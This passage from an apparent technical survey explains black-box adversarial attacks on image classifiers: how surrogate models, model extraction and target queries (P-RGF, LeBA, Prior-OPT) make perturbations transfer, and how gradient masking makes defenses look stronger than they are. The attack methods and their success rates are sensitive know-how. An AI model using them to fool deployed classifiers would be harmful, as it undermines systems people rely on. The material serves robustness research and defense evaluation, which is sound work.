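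Their theoretical guarantee is a lower bound on the probability of transfer. For an effective attack, this bound is at most about 1 − √(2 − 2S), where S is the lowest gradient similarity on any image, so it is positive only if S is above 0.5. The measured averages were far below 0.5, so the theorem is useful for choosing what to measure but doesn't guarantee that any of these attacks will work.

### When the target is robust too

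The best surrogate also depends on how the target was trained. In the experiments by Awad and colleagues described in the first section, adversarially trained targets were far more vulnerable to attacks from adversarially trained surrogates than from ordinary ones. The study tested eight small surrogates against sixteen larger targets, using 2,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. When surrogate and target were both adversarially trained, the target's accuracy fell to 9.02% if both were convolutional networks and to 11.95% if both were vision transformers.

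Their attack already averages gradients over 20 versions of the picture, ranging from nearly black to full brightness. Robust surrogates kept their advantage anyway, so they probably offer something besides a less noisy gradient. Zhang and colleagues' similarity measurements suggest that this may be a closer match to adversarially trained targets. Against an adversarially trained VGG-16, the average cosine was 0.131 for an ordinary surrogate and 0.178 for an adversarially trained one. Against an ordinary VGG-16, the two surrogates were almost equal, at 0.141 and 0.139.

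The bilevel method of Liu and colleagues adapts the surrogate during the attack. At each step, it changes the picture to raise the surrogate's loss, then changes the surrogate's weights to lower the loss on both the altered and original pictures. This resembles brief adversarial training on the pictures under attack. The method uses the result to choose a better starting point, restoring the original weights before each new round, and then runs an ordinary attack from there. Liu and colleagues report a 26.2% gain in attack success over 16 existing attacks and ten ImageNet targets. That gain may come partly from a second network, Inception-v3, which the method also uses to choose the starting point, rather than from adapting the weights.

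### The Scissors Effect

Jiang and Chen tested whether averaging gradients over altered copies of a picture helps every surrogate, or at least does no harm, as it should if smoother gradients are always better. They used input diversity, a common technique that randomly resizes the picture and pads it back to its original size before the attack computes each gradient. Over many steps, the attack in effect averages over resized pictures.

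On ImageNet, resizing raised the success of an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate from 44.0% to 58.6%, averaged over four targets. It lowered the success of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 76.0% to 65.7%. Jiang and Chen call this split the Scissors Effect. In their series of ResNet-50s with different adversarial training budgets, resizing raised success by 13.0 percentage points for the ordinary surrogate but lowered it by 5.5 points at a budget of 0.5/255 and by 12.5 points at 2/255. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10 and almost absent on CIFAR-100.

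They explain the split with a simple model. The surrogate's gradient consists of a signal that the target shares, plus random noise. Let ρ be the squared length of the signal divided by that of the noise. The cosine between the gradient and the signal is then about

√(ρ / (ρ + 1))

Averaging over resized copies leaves only a fraction k of the squared noise, relative to the signal. But resizing also turns the signal, so that its cosine with the original signal is c. The cosine after averaging is

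c √(ρ / (ρ + k))

Averaging therefore helps if ρ is below (c² − k)/(1 − c²) and hurts above that value. Jiang and Chen measured ρ at about 1 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 37 for the adversarially trained one. With invented values of c = 0.95 and k = 0.05, averaging raises the cosine from 0.71 to 0.93 for the ordinary network but lowers it from 0.99 to 0.95 for the robust one, because the robust network's gradient had little noise to remove.

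Some of their measurements fit this model. Averaging 20 resized copies reduced the variance of the gradient for all six ordinary surrogates and increased it for eight of nine robust ones, although it changed the gradient by a similar amount in both groups. When they tested resizing and shifting the picture separately, resizing reduced performance by 9.7 points for robust surrogates and shifting reduced it by 2.3. Both helped with ordinary surrogates.

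Jiang and Chen also used the model to predict whether resizing would help seven surrogates they hadn't yet attacked with, but only two of the predictions were right. They had estimated the model's constants from real gradients and calculated a threshold for each surrogate. The thresholds corresponded to a ρ of 1.4 or less, which would mean that resizing harms DenseNet-121, whose ρ was 1.7, but resizing raised its success by 14 points. Jiang and Chen note that they measured the constants by averaging 20 copies, whereas the attack uses one random copy per step.

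A cruder rule, which uses resizing if the surrogate's local gradient consistency is 0.92 or lower, got all seven cases right, although one of the effects was too small to distinguish from zero. Jiang and Chen fixed the threshold and recorded the predictions before running the attacks. But a rule based only on whether the surrogate had adversarial training would also have been right in all seven. In a wider comparison on three datasets, each rule was right in 21 of 27 cases.

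One surrogate, the ResNet-50 with a training budget of 8/255, doesn't fit the explanation. Its gradient was noisy, with a ρ of 0.4, and averaging greatly reduced the noise. Resizing should therefore have helped, but the surrogate did 6.6 points worse with it.

### How much of the variation do these measures explain?

Zhang and colleagues compared gradient similarity and smoothness with attack success across their surrogates, separately for each target and attack budget. The table gives the share of the variation in success that a linear fit explains for one target, a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

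| Attack budget | Similarity alone | Smoothness alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 83% | 29% | 91% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 44% | 89% |
| 16/255 | 58% | 57% | 88% |

Similarity between the two gradients matters most for small changes to the picture. With a larger budget, the attack moves further from the point where the gradients were compared, so it matters more whether the surrogate's gradient stays the same along the way. Across the eight targets and three budgets, the two measures together explained 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer.

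Those percentages probably overstate how well the measures would predict the success of a new surrogate. Zhang and colleagues calculated them on the same surrogates they used to fit the lines, and many of those surrogates differed from one another in only one setting. All the surrogates for a given dataset also had the same architecture.

Accuracy correlated only weakly with success, between −0.26 and 0.29. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept their surrogates reasonably accurate, so accuracy may still matter for a badly trained surrogate. LeNet's poor results, and those of the previous section's surrogate trained on 1,000 images, come from outside that accuracy range.

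The evidence for the trade-off is mostly correlational. Changing the adversarial training budget changes transfer, but it also changes smoothness, similarity and the network's learned features. None of these experiments varied smoothness while holding similarity fixed. The linear formula does give a direct reason to expect similarity to affect transfer, at least for short steps.

Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of a picture is better causal evidence, because it changes the gradient without changing the surrogate's weights. But it raises similarity as well as smoothness, so it can't separate their effects. Wu and colleagues came closest to isolating the noise. They split a ResNet-34's gradient for one picture into its average over 1,000 noisy copies and the remainder. A small step along either part fooled the ResNet-34. A small step along the average also fooled a DenseNet-121, but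 even a large step along the remainder did not.

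## Can queries to the target correct a poor surrogate?

Averaging a surrogate's gradient over noisy copies of an image removes noise but adds no information about the target. An attacker who can query the target can get that information by training the surrogate on the target's outputs before the attack, or by testing the surrogate's gradient on the target during the attack and relying on it only as much as it helps.

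### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers that returned only a class name. They built the surrogate, which they call a substitute, in rounds:

1. The attacker collects a few inputs, such as ten images of each handwritten digit, and asks the target to label them.
2. The attacker trains the surrogate from scratch on the labeled inputs.
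3. For each input x, the attacker makes a new one, x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_c(x)). Here F_c is the surrogate's output for the class c that the target gave x, and the step size λ is usually 0.1.
4. The target labels the new inputs, and the attacker adds them to the training set and returns to step 2.

Each round doubles the training set. The new inputs lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the target's answers there say most about where its own decision boundary is. Inputs chosen with random noise didn't work, because surrogates trained on them failed to learn. An early surrogate's gradient may be poor, but this does limited harm, since the target still labels whatever inputs it leads to. (NEUZZ's retraining works in a similar way.)

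The main test targeted a digit classifier with 94.97% accuracy that the online service MetaMind trained and hosted. One surrogate started from 150 standard test images and another from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. The attack was FGSM with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Starting images | Surrogate's accuracy at first | After six rounds | Altered images that fooled the target |
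|---|---|---|---|
| 150 test images | 24.9% | 81.2% | 84.2% |
| 100 hand-drawn digits | 18.7% | 67.0% | 78.7% |

The second surrogate, trained on 6,400 labeled inputs, misclassified a third of ordinary digits, but adversarial examples made with it still fooled the target almost four times out of five. The large perturbation budget helped. Against another digit classifier, attacks built on a surrogate succeeded 22% of the time at a budget of 0.25 and 85% of the time at 0.5.

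Papernot and colleagues conclude that a surrogate's accuracy and its transfer are not strongly correlated. On traffic signs, a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred as well as or better than two with 71%. Yet across the nine surrogate architectures they compared on digits, accuracy and transfer have a correlation of 0.88. Most of that correlation comes from differences between the architectures. The most accurate surrogate, which also transferred best, was a copy of the target's architecture, and the three without convolutional layers were the least accurate and transferred worst. Among the other five, whose accuracies ranged from 75% to 79%, accuracy had no clear relationship with transfer.

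They also attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using either a neural network or a logistic regression as the surrogate. The table shows how often the target misclassified the altered images. For the last row, the researchers used fewer queries by extending only a random sample of the training set in later rounds and by periodically reversing the direction of the step.

| Queries | Amazon, network | Amazon, logistic | Google, network | Google, logistic |
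|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% |
| 2,000, with savings | 95.7% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 97.7% |

Amazon's classifier was itself a logistic regression, which probably explains why the simpler surrogate did better against it after 800 queries.

There is also some direct evidence that the queries improved the surrogate's gradient. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the surrogate's and the target's gradients pixel by pixel. Near the center of the image, where the digits are, the signs agreed more often than the half expected by chance, and the agreement grew over the rounds. Surrogates whose adversarial examples transferred less well had fewer pixels where the signs usually agreed.

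### Does higher fidelity give better gradients?

A surrogate trained on the target's answers also learns some of the target's mistakes. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) therefore distinguish a surrogate's accuracy from its fidelity, or agreement with the target, and argue that an attacker should care about fidelity. Accuracy and fidelity are usually close when the target is accurate. With 4,000 queries and a large set of unlabeled images, their surrogate for a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 93.3% accuracy and 94.0% fidelity.

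Fidelity on ordinary images can be misleading, because an attack uses the surrogate on altered ones. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier for small pictures of clothing. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images, but on only 67.1% of images that FGSM had altered to fool the target. Giving a copy the same initial weights and the same order of training data as the target raised agreement on the altered images only to 73.6%. These figures show how quickly agreement falls as images move away from the training data, but they are not transfer rates, because the attack used the target's own gradient.

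A surrogate that gives the same output scores as the target on every input also has the same gradient. Jagielski and colleagues came close to this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Such a network is linear except where a hidden unit switches on or off. Their method moves along a line through the input space until the slope changes. The difference between the slopes on either side gives that unit's weights, up to their scale and overall sign. Further queries determine the sign, and algebra then gives the last layer. A refined version adds some training to correct the remaining numerical errors.

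PGD attacks on these copies fooled the target every time, for networks with up to 400,000 parameters. But copying the largest network took about 4.8 million queries, and the target had to return its raw scores in 64-bit precision. The method also didn't work on deeper networks.

The evidence on ordinary, imperfect copies is mixed. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) tested text classifiers built on the language model BERT. Attacks using copies of the target were up to about twice as effective as other black-box attacks, and more queries improved both the copies' fidelity and their attacks. However, *Army of Thieves* (2023) describes copies of a ResNet-34 image classifier that had high accuracy and agreement with the target but different architectures from it. Only 52% to 60% of the attacks made on three of these copies transferred, fewer than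 when the copy had the target's architecture. High fidelity on ordinary images therefore does not guarantee a similar decision boundary. Neither comparison varied fidelity alone.

### A surrogate for a classifier without weights

*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) used a surrogate to attack a type of classifier that has no useful gradient. The classifier stores patterns in memory instead of learning weights. It converts each pixel to bits by comparing it with a few thresholds, looks up groups of bits in tables of patterns seen during training, and chooses the class with the most matches. Like a program's branches, its output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold.

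The surrogate was an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained to match the target's scores on handwritten digits. Gradient attacks with a budget of 0.15 per pixel fooled this surrogate on 89% to 95% of the images. The table shows how many of those successful attacks also fooled the target, depending on how many bits the target used per pixel, and gives results for an attack that used only queries.

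| Bits per pixel | Pixels that could cross a threshold | One step (FGSM) | 40 steps (PGD) | Ten steps with momentum | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 7.4% | 60.2% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 74.9% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 21.2% | 17.1% | 25.5% | 89.6% |
| 6 | 100% | 23.6% | 30.8% | 39.7% | 94.8% |

Coutinho and colleagues don't report how often the surrogate agreed with the target, so we can't tell whether low fidelity caused the poor transfer. In the first three rows, the budget is a large part of the problem, because hardly any pixels were close enough to a threshold for the attack to change their bits. Even a perfect surrogate would have helped little there. With six bits, every pixel was within reach of a threshold, yet at least 60% of the successes on the surrogate still failed on the target.

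The query attack changes one pixel at a time, moving it just across a threshold, and uses the target's scores to decide whether to keep the change. Its budget limits the total length of the change rather than the change to each pixel. It can therefore alter a few pixels a lot, so its success rates are not directly comparable with the others. But the attack was designed around the thresholds, which the smooth surrogate doesn't have. Training the surrogate on altered images as well as the original digits, as Papernot and colleagues did, might have given it more information about where the thresholds are.

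### Testing the surrogate's gradient on the target

Cheng and colleagues use queries to correct the direction of each attack step, without retraining the surrogate. Their method, prior-guided random gradient-free estimation (P-RGF), needs a target that returns scores, from which the attacker can calculate the loss f. One extra query then measures the loss's slope along any direction u of length 1:

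slope along u ≈ (f(x + σu) − f(x)) / σ

where σ is small. Without a surrogate, the attacker can measure the slopes along q random directions, multiply each direction by its slope, and average the results. This is the plain random gradient-free method (RGF). With 50 queries and the 270,000 elements of an ImageNet picture, the estimate typically has a cosine similarity of only 0.014 with the true gradient.

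P-RGF tilts the random directions toward the surrogate's gradient:

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r

Here v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, r is a random direction perpendicular to it, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The best weight depends on the gradient similarity α, which the attacker has to estimate:

α = (slope of f along v) / ‖∇f‖

The attacker measures the slope along v with a single query and reverses v if the slope is negative. To estimate ‖∇f‖, the length of the target's gradient, the attacker measures the slopes along ten random directions. The average squared slope is about ‖∇f‖²/D, where D is the number of elements, so multiplying it by D and taking the square root gives the estimate.

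If D is 270,000, the average squared slope is 0.0001, and the slope along v is 0.26, then the estimated length is √(270,000 × 0.0001) = √27, or about 5.2, and α is 0.26/5.2 = 0.05. With ten directions, the estimated length is typically off by about 22%, which is accurate enough to tell a useful surrogate from a useless one.

The table compares Cheng and colleagues' best weight with a fixed weight of 0.5, using their formulas with 50 queries per step and 270,000 elements.

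| Surrogate's similarity (α) | Best λ | Estimate's similarity, best λ | Estimate's similarity, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.004 |

When the similarity α is above about 0.019, the best weight is 1, and the attacker follows the surrogate's gradient without making the 50 queries. A surrogate with a similarity of 0.02 is very poor, but 50 random directions in 270,000 dimensions give even less information. Below 0.019, the weight falls with α and reaches zero when α is about 0.0019. The attack is then an ordinary random search, except that it has used some queries to check α.

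With a fixed weight of 0.5, a surrogate whose similarity is 0.01 or less makes the estimate worse than using no surrogate. All 50 directions share the same component along v, so the error from that component doesn't average out as the random errors do.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-152 surrogate and allowing up to 10,000 queries per image. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack.

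| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate (RGF) | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 935 | 99.5%, 809 |
| Fixed weight of 0.5 | 96.5%, 1,119 | 97.3%, 1,075 | 98.3%, 990 |
| Fixed weight of 0.05 | 97.8%, 1,021 | 99.7%, 888 | 99.6%, 790 |
| Calculated weight (P-RGF) | 98.1%, 745 | 99.8%, 521 | 99.6%, 452 |

The calculated weight cut queries by more than 40% on every target. With the fixed weight of 0.5, attacks on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 succeeded less often and needed more queries than with no surrogate, even though the surrogate was the same well-trained network. The surrogate's gradient was useful early in an attack but became less similar to the target's as the picture changed, and a fixed weight doesn't account for this.

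### Updating the surrogate during the attack

P-RGF discards the information from its queries after each step. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the target's answers to tune the surrogates while attacking a batch of images. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) proposes LeBA, which trains the surrogate's gradient directly.

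LeBA alternates between two kinds of attack. At intervals, it runs an ordinary gradient attack on the surrogate and keeps the result if the target's loss goes up. In between, it picks a small patch of the picture, favoring places where the surrogate's gradient is large, and tries making the patch slightly brighter or darker. Each trial also measures a slope of the target. If a change Δ takes the target's probability for the correct class from P to P′, then log P′ − log P is approximately the slope of the log-probability along Δ. After collecting 24 trials, LeBA trains the surrogate to reduce the average of

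(s · Δ − γ (log P′ − log P))²

where s is the surrogate's own gradient of the log-probability and γ corrects for a difference in scale between the two models. This is close to the version of Sobolev training that matches slopes along random directions, except that the attack has already made the queries for another purpose. A second term in the loss matches the probabilities themselves.

Yang and colleagues ran several attacks on the same 1,000 pictures as Cheng and colleagues, again with a ResNet-152 surrogate. Square Attack uses no surrogate and searches by changing random square blocks of the picture.

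| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | 97.6%, 751 | 98.7%, 230 | 99.9%, 686 |
| Square Attack (no surrogate) | 99.4%, 352 | 99.8%, 401 | 100.0%, 142 |
| LeBA without updates | 99.2%, 296 | 99.9%, 187 | 99.9%, 166 |
| LeBA | 99.4%, 244 | 99.9%, 179 | 99.9%, 146 |

Updating the surrogate reduced queries by 18% on Inception-v3, 12% on VGG-16 and 5% on ResNet-50, which the ResNet-152 surrogate already resembled. On Inception-v3, matching only the slopes reduced the average to 258 queries, while matching only the probabilities reduced it to 277. This suggests that most of the benefit came from correcting the gradient.

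The correction also carried over to new pictures. Yang and colleagues took the surrogate that had learned from the first 1,000 pictures, stopped updating it, and used it to attack 1,000 new ones. The attack needed 151 queries on average against Inception-v3, compared with 183 with the original surrogate.

Updating seems to have helped less when the surrogate started out worse. With a VGG-16 surrogate, attacks on Inception-v3 took 337 queries without updates and 338 with them. Updating raised the success rate from 98.7% to 99.1%, and the extra successes were probably on difficult pictures that took many queries. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, updating saved about 8% of queries with the VGG-16 surrogate, compared with 19% with ResNet-152. These figures suggest that the method is sensitive to the choice of surrogate, although Yang and colleagues conclude that it is not.

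### When is a poor surrogate worse than none?

A surrogate can make a query attack worse if the attack gives too much weight to the surrogate's gradient, as happened with the fixed weight of 0.5. An attack that measures how similar the surrogate's gradient is to the target's avoids most of this risk. In P-RGF, these checks add about two queries to every 50, so even a useless surrogate should raise the number of queries by only about 4%.

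Training a surrogate from queries is riskier, because the attacker must use the queries before knowing how good the surrogate will be. Papernot and colleagues needed only a few thousand queries for handwritten digits, but Jagielski and colleagues used about 130,000 to label a tenth of the ImageNet training set. With that many queries, Square Attack can fool a classifier on hundreds of ImageNet pictures. Training a surrogate this way is therefore worthwhile only if the attacker has many pictures to alter, or if the target would detect or block repeated queries about similar pictures. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) also criticizes such surrogates for the amount of computation needed to make them resemble the target.

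A surrogate that saves queries may still be a poor choice if a search method without one works better. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, Square Attack did much better than P-RGF on Inception-v3 and VGG-16, and slightly better than LeBA on VGG-16. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) reports that Square Attack fooled Inception-v3 on 99.6% of ImageNet pictures with an average of 221 queries, and a vision transformer on 99.9% with an average of 204. The median for Inception-v3 was 31 queries, so even a perfect surrogate could save very few on half of the pictures. The paper's own attack needed significantly fewer queries than Square Attack on the hardest 5% of pictures.

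### Targets that return only a label

Surrogates are more useful when the target returns only a class name, because each answer then contains much less information. The attack in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) searches for the direction in which the target's decision boundary is closest to the original picture. Measuring the distance to the boundary in one direction takes many queries, but a single query can show whether a slight change of direction shortens or lengthens that distance. An older attack, Sign-OPT, estimates a gradient from many of these yes-or-no answers.

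Adding the surrogate's gradient as just one more yes-or-no direction loses most of its benefit. Suppose the picture has 270,000 elements, the attack tests 50 directions, and the surrogate's gradient has a similarity of 0.1 to the true gradient. By Ma and colleagues' formulas, the estimate's expected similarity is 0.011 without the surrogate and 0.025 with it, both well below the surrogate's own 0.1. Their preferred method, Prior-OPT, uses extra queries to measure how much the distance changes along the surrogate's gradient, and weights that gradient accordingly. This keeps the estimate's similarity at about 0.1. If the surrogate's gradient is useless, the measured change is close to zero, so the gradient gets almost no weight.

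Prior-OPT used fewer queries than 11 earlier methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) then added momentum to this kind of ray search, in versions with and without surrogates. Both versions outperformed 13 earlier attacks, and the one with surrogates was more efficient.

Comparisons on standard benchmarks may overstate how well surrogates work, however. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, for example, the surrogate was trained on ImageNet, like the targets. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found that transfer attacks commonly assume access to the target's training data and knowledge of how many classes it has, which makes transfer look stronger than it is. An attacker without that information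 would probably start with a surrogate less similar to the target, and would have more reason to check its gradient against the target.

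## When does a bad gradient make a system look safer than it is?

An attack can fail because it followed a bad gradient, so its failure doesn't show that the system is robust. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of pictures correctly, but for 85% of all pictures, some change within the perturbation budget would turn a correct label into a wrong one. Its true accuracy under attack is 5%. If an attack with a poor gradient finds such a change for only 40% of all pictures, the measured accuracy is 50%. That figure is only an upper limit on the true accuracy, and a better attack can lower it. Similarly, a day of fuzzing without a crash is little evidence of safety if the network guiding the fuzzer predicts no better than chance.

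The target's own gradient can also mislead an attack. In gradient masking, a model's gradients are useless to gradient-guided attacks, but other attacks can still fool the model. An evaluator with full access to such a model may do worse than an outsider who uses a surrogate.

### Training that spoils the gradient

Adversarial training can cause masking if the attack used in training is weak. To save time, researchers often create the altered pictures with a single gradient step, then train the model to minimize its average loss on those pictures. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) points out that a model can achieve a low loss either by resisting every change within the budget or by having a gradient that leads the single step to a harmless change.

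Suppose that the loss depends on the change d to one pixel as follows:

L(d) = 1 + 5d − 0.2 sin(50d)

The slope at d = 0 is −5, so with a budget of 0.1 the attack lowers the pixel by 0.1. This reduces the loss from 1 to 0.31. Raising the pixel by the same amount would have increased the loss to 1.69, but the model is never trained on that picture. The misleading slope exists only close to the original picture. At d = 0.05 and d = −0.05 the slope is +13, so an attack that first takes a small random step moves the pixel in the right direction.

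Tramèr and colleagues used such a random step against an Inception v3 classifier trained on ImageNet with a one-step attack. Two of them had helped train it in earlier work. The table gives error rates at a budget of 16/256. Both models misclassify 22.0% of unaltered pictures.

| Attack | Ordinary model | Model trained against one step |
|---|---|---|
| One step, model's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
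| One step, gradient of an Inception v4 surrogate | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The trained model looks almost immune to attacks that use its own gradient. But attacks that used the surrogate's gradient caused more errors, and so did attacks that took a random first step instead of a gradient step. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the model's local gradients are "worse than random directions". On a second model they tested, Inception ResNet v2, the gradient first step worked better than the random one. Two gradient steps caused an error rate of 41.6%, compared with 37.5% for the attack with a random start.

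The masked model's gradient had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary model, so an evaluator who checked only whether it had vanished would have seen nothing wrong. The masked model was also a worse surrogate, because one-step attacks made on it caused an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for attacks made on the ordinary model.

### Defenses that fell once the gradient was repaired

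*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses published at that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against attackers with full access to the model, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets the original papers set.

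The repairs depended on what caused the masking. Thermometer encoding, for example, converts each pixel to a row of bits, so that a value of 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. The encoding is flat between thresholds, like a program's output, so it has no useful derivative. The attack runs the picture through the real encoding but uses the derivative of a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. If a defense cleans up the picture and changes it only slightly, the attack can use a derivative of 1 for that step, as if the step did nothing.

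This is a surrogate for a single component of the target. Its gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack may need more steps, but the gradient was accurate enough to defeat these defenses. Using the smooth surrogate for the output as well as the gradient worked far less well and failed completely against one defense.

Other defenses add randomness, so the gradient for one random draw may not work for the next. To handle this, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws. A few defenses run such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. The attack can then search over a different set of variables or substitute a simpler derivative.

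| Defense | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations such as quilting | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves pictures toward more typical ones | 46% | 9% |

The two defenses without masked gradients both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for either, although one defense kept only 15% accuracy. The other, the multi-step method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47%.

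### Using a surrogate to expose masking

Some masked models have no component that an evaluator can isolate and replace. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, trace one such case to label smoothing, which trains a model to give the correct class a probability of 1 − δ instead of 1 and to divide δ among the other classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with large random changes to the pictures followed by one FGSM step. PGD reduced the model's accuracy to about zero without label smoothing, but only to about 75% with δ = 0.75. The effect was much smaller when they trained with ten attack steps instead of one.

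The G-PGA attack takes ordinary signed steps within the budget but changes the loss that it climbs. Let f be the target, h a surrogate without masking, x the original picture and x′ the altered one. One part of the loss increases as the target's class scores f(x′) move closer in direction to h(x′) and away from f(x). The other part rescales f(x′) to length 1, multiplies each class score by the surrogate's score for that class, and measures how wrong the result is. The attack still differentiates through the target, so it needs full access to it, but the surrogate supplies a direction where the target's usual loss gives a poor one.

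Naseer and colleagues tested this on Feature Scattering and Adversarial Vertex Mixup, two published defenses that use label smoothing. They also tested their own training method, which deliberately masks gradients, and two multi-step methods, one by Mądry and colleagues and a variant called TRADES. The table shows accuracy at a budget of 8/255, after 100 steps of PGD or 50 steps of G-PGA.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, G-PGA | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, G-PGA |
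|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 46.8% | 44.7% | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| TRADES | 53.1% | 51.9% | 28.3% | 25.4% |
| Feature Scattering | 68.6% | 40.9% | 42.0% | 1.1% |
| Adversarial Vertex Mixup | 70.4% | 46.4% | 43.2% | 1.9% |
| Deliberately masked | 72.9% | 29.7% | 39.5% | 1.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the deliberately masked model looks the most robust under PGD but is the least robust under G-PGA. The two multi-step methods lose only one to three points from PGD to G-PGA, so a large gap between the two attacks is a useful sign of masking.

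An attack can also expose the problem without a surrogate. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, includes a version of PGD whose loss uses the gaps between class scores. This version reduced Feature Scattering's accuracy to 3.0% on CIFAR-100 but only to 48.9% on CIFAR-10, so the surrogate helped more on CIFAR-10. Naseer and colleagues also found that the most effective surrogate had light adversarial training, which fits the earlier results on slightly robust surrogates. An ordinary surrogate also worked but needed more steps.

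### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Image classifiers usually learn from the correct label of each picture. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, instead had the network guess a class, uniformly at random half the time, and rewarded it when the guess was right. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network's accuracy under PGD attack rose from 5.0% to 55.8%, while its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 90.7% to 88.5%.

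Almost all of this gain disappears under an attack that doesn't use the target's gradient. The table shows accuracy under four attacks, with and without added adversarial training.

| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement | Supervised, adversarial | Reinforcement, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| Gradient attack from AutoAttack | 15.4% | 16.7% | 24.9% | 36.3% |
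| Transfer from the supervised network | | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |
| Square Attack (no gradient) | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |

A stronger attack that still uses gradients removes nearly all the benefit of reinforcement learning alone. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the training makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not eliminate them. During PGD, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 for the supervised network and about −0.2 for the reinforcement-learning network, so each step on the latter tended to undo part of the one before.

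Their own results show how badly PGD failed. The PGD attack in the table limits the total length of the change, and at a limit of 2.0 it left the reinforcement-learning network with 69.1% accuracy. A second version, which limited the change in each pixel to 8/255 and used only the gradient's signs, left it with 15.8%. Changing each pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture by at most 8/255 gives a total length of at most 1.74, so every picture that fooled the network in the second test was also within the first test's limit. The first attack missed most of them.

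Zou and colleagues suggest that signed steps are less affected by small and unstable gradients. Small gradients alone shouldn't matter, however, because their other attack rescales each gradient to length 1. Saturation could still cause the difference by making gradients nearly zero. Attack software often guards against division by zero, so a nearly zero gradient can produce almost no movement after rescaling but a full step when the attack uses signs.

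The attack also seems to have failed on an ordinary ResNet-18, which kept 46.1% accuracy at a limit of 7.0. Zou and colleagues credit the network's architecture for this, but in Zimmer and Karame's experiments, transferred changes of at most 8/255 per pixel altered every prediction of a ResNet-18 trained with default settings.

Reinforcement learning combined with adversarial training is more promising, since it keeps its advantage under Square Attack and transfer attacks. But Zou and colleagues trained for 2,000 epochs with reinforcement learning and 100 with labels, so longer training may explain some of the difference. A supervised network with 2,000 epochs of adversarial training would be a fairer comparison.

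### Training against weak attacks

A bad gradient during training can leave a model less robust, as well as making it look more robust in tests. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where δ is any change within the budget. The inner loop approximates the maximum by running an attack on each batch of training pictures, and the outer loop updates the weights on the results. If the inner attack is weak, the model learns to resist only weak changes. Athalye and colleagues saw this with thermometer encoding. An adversarially trained model with the encoding kept 80% accuracy under the attack used in its training but only 30% under theirs, whereas adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%.

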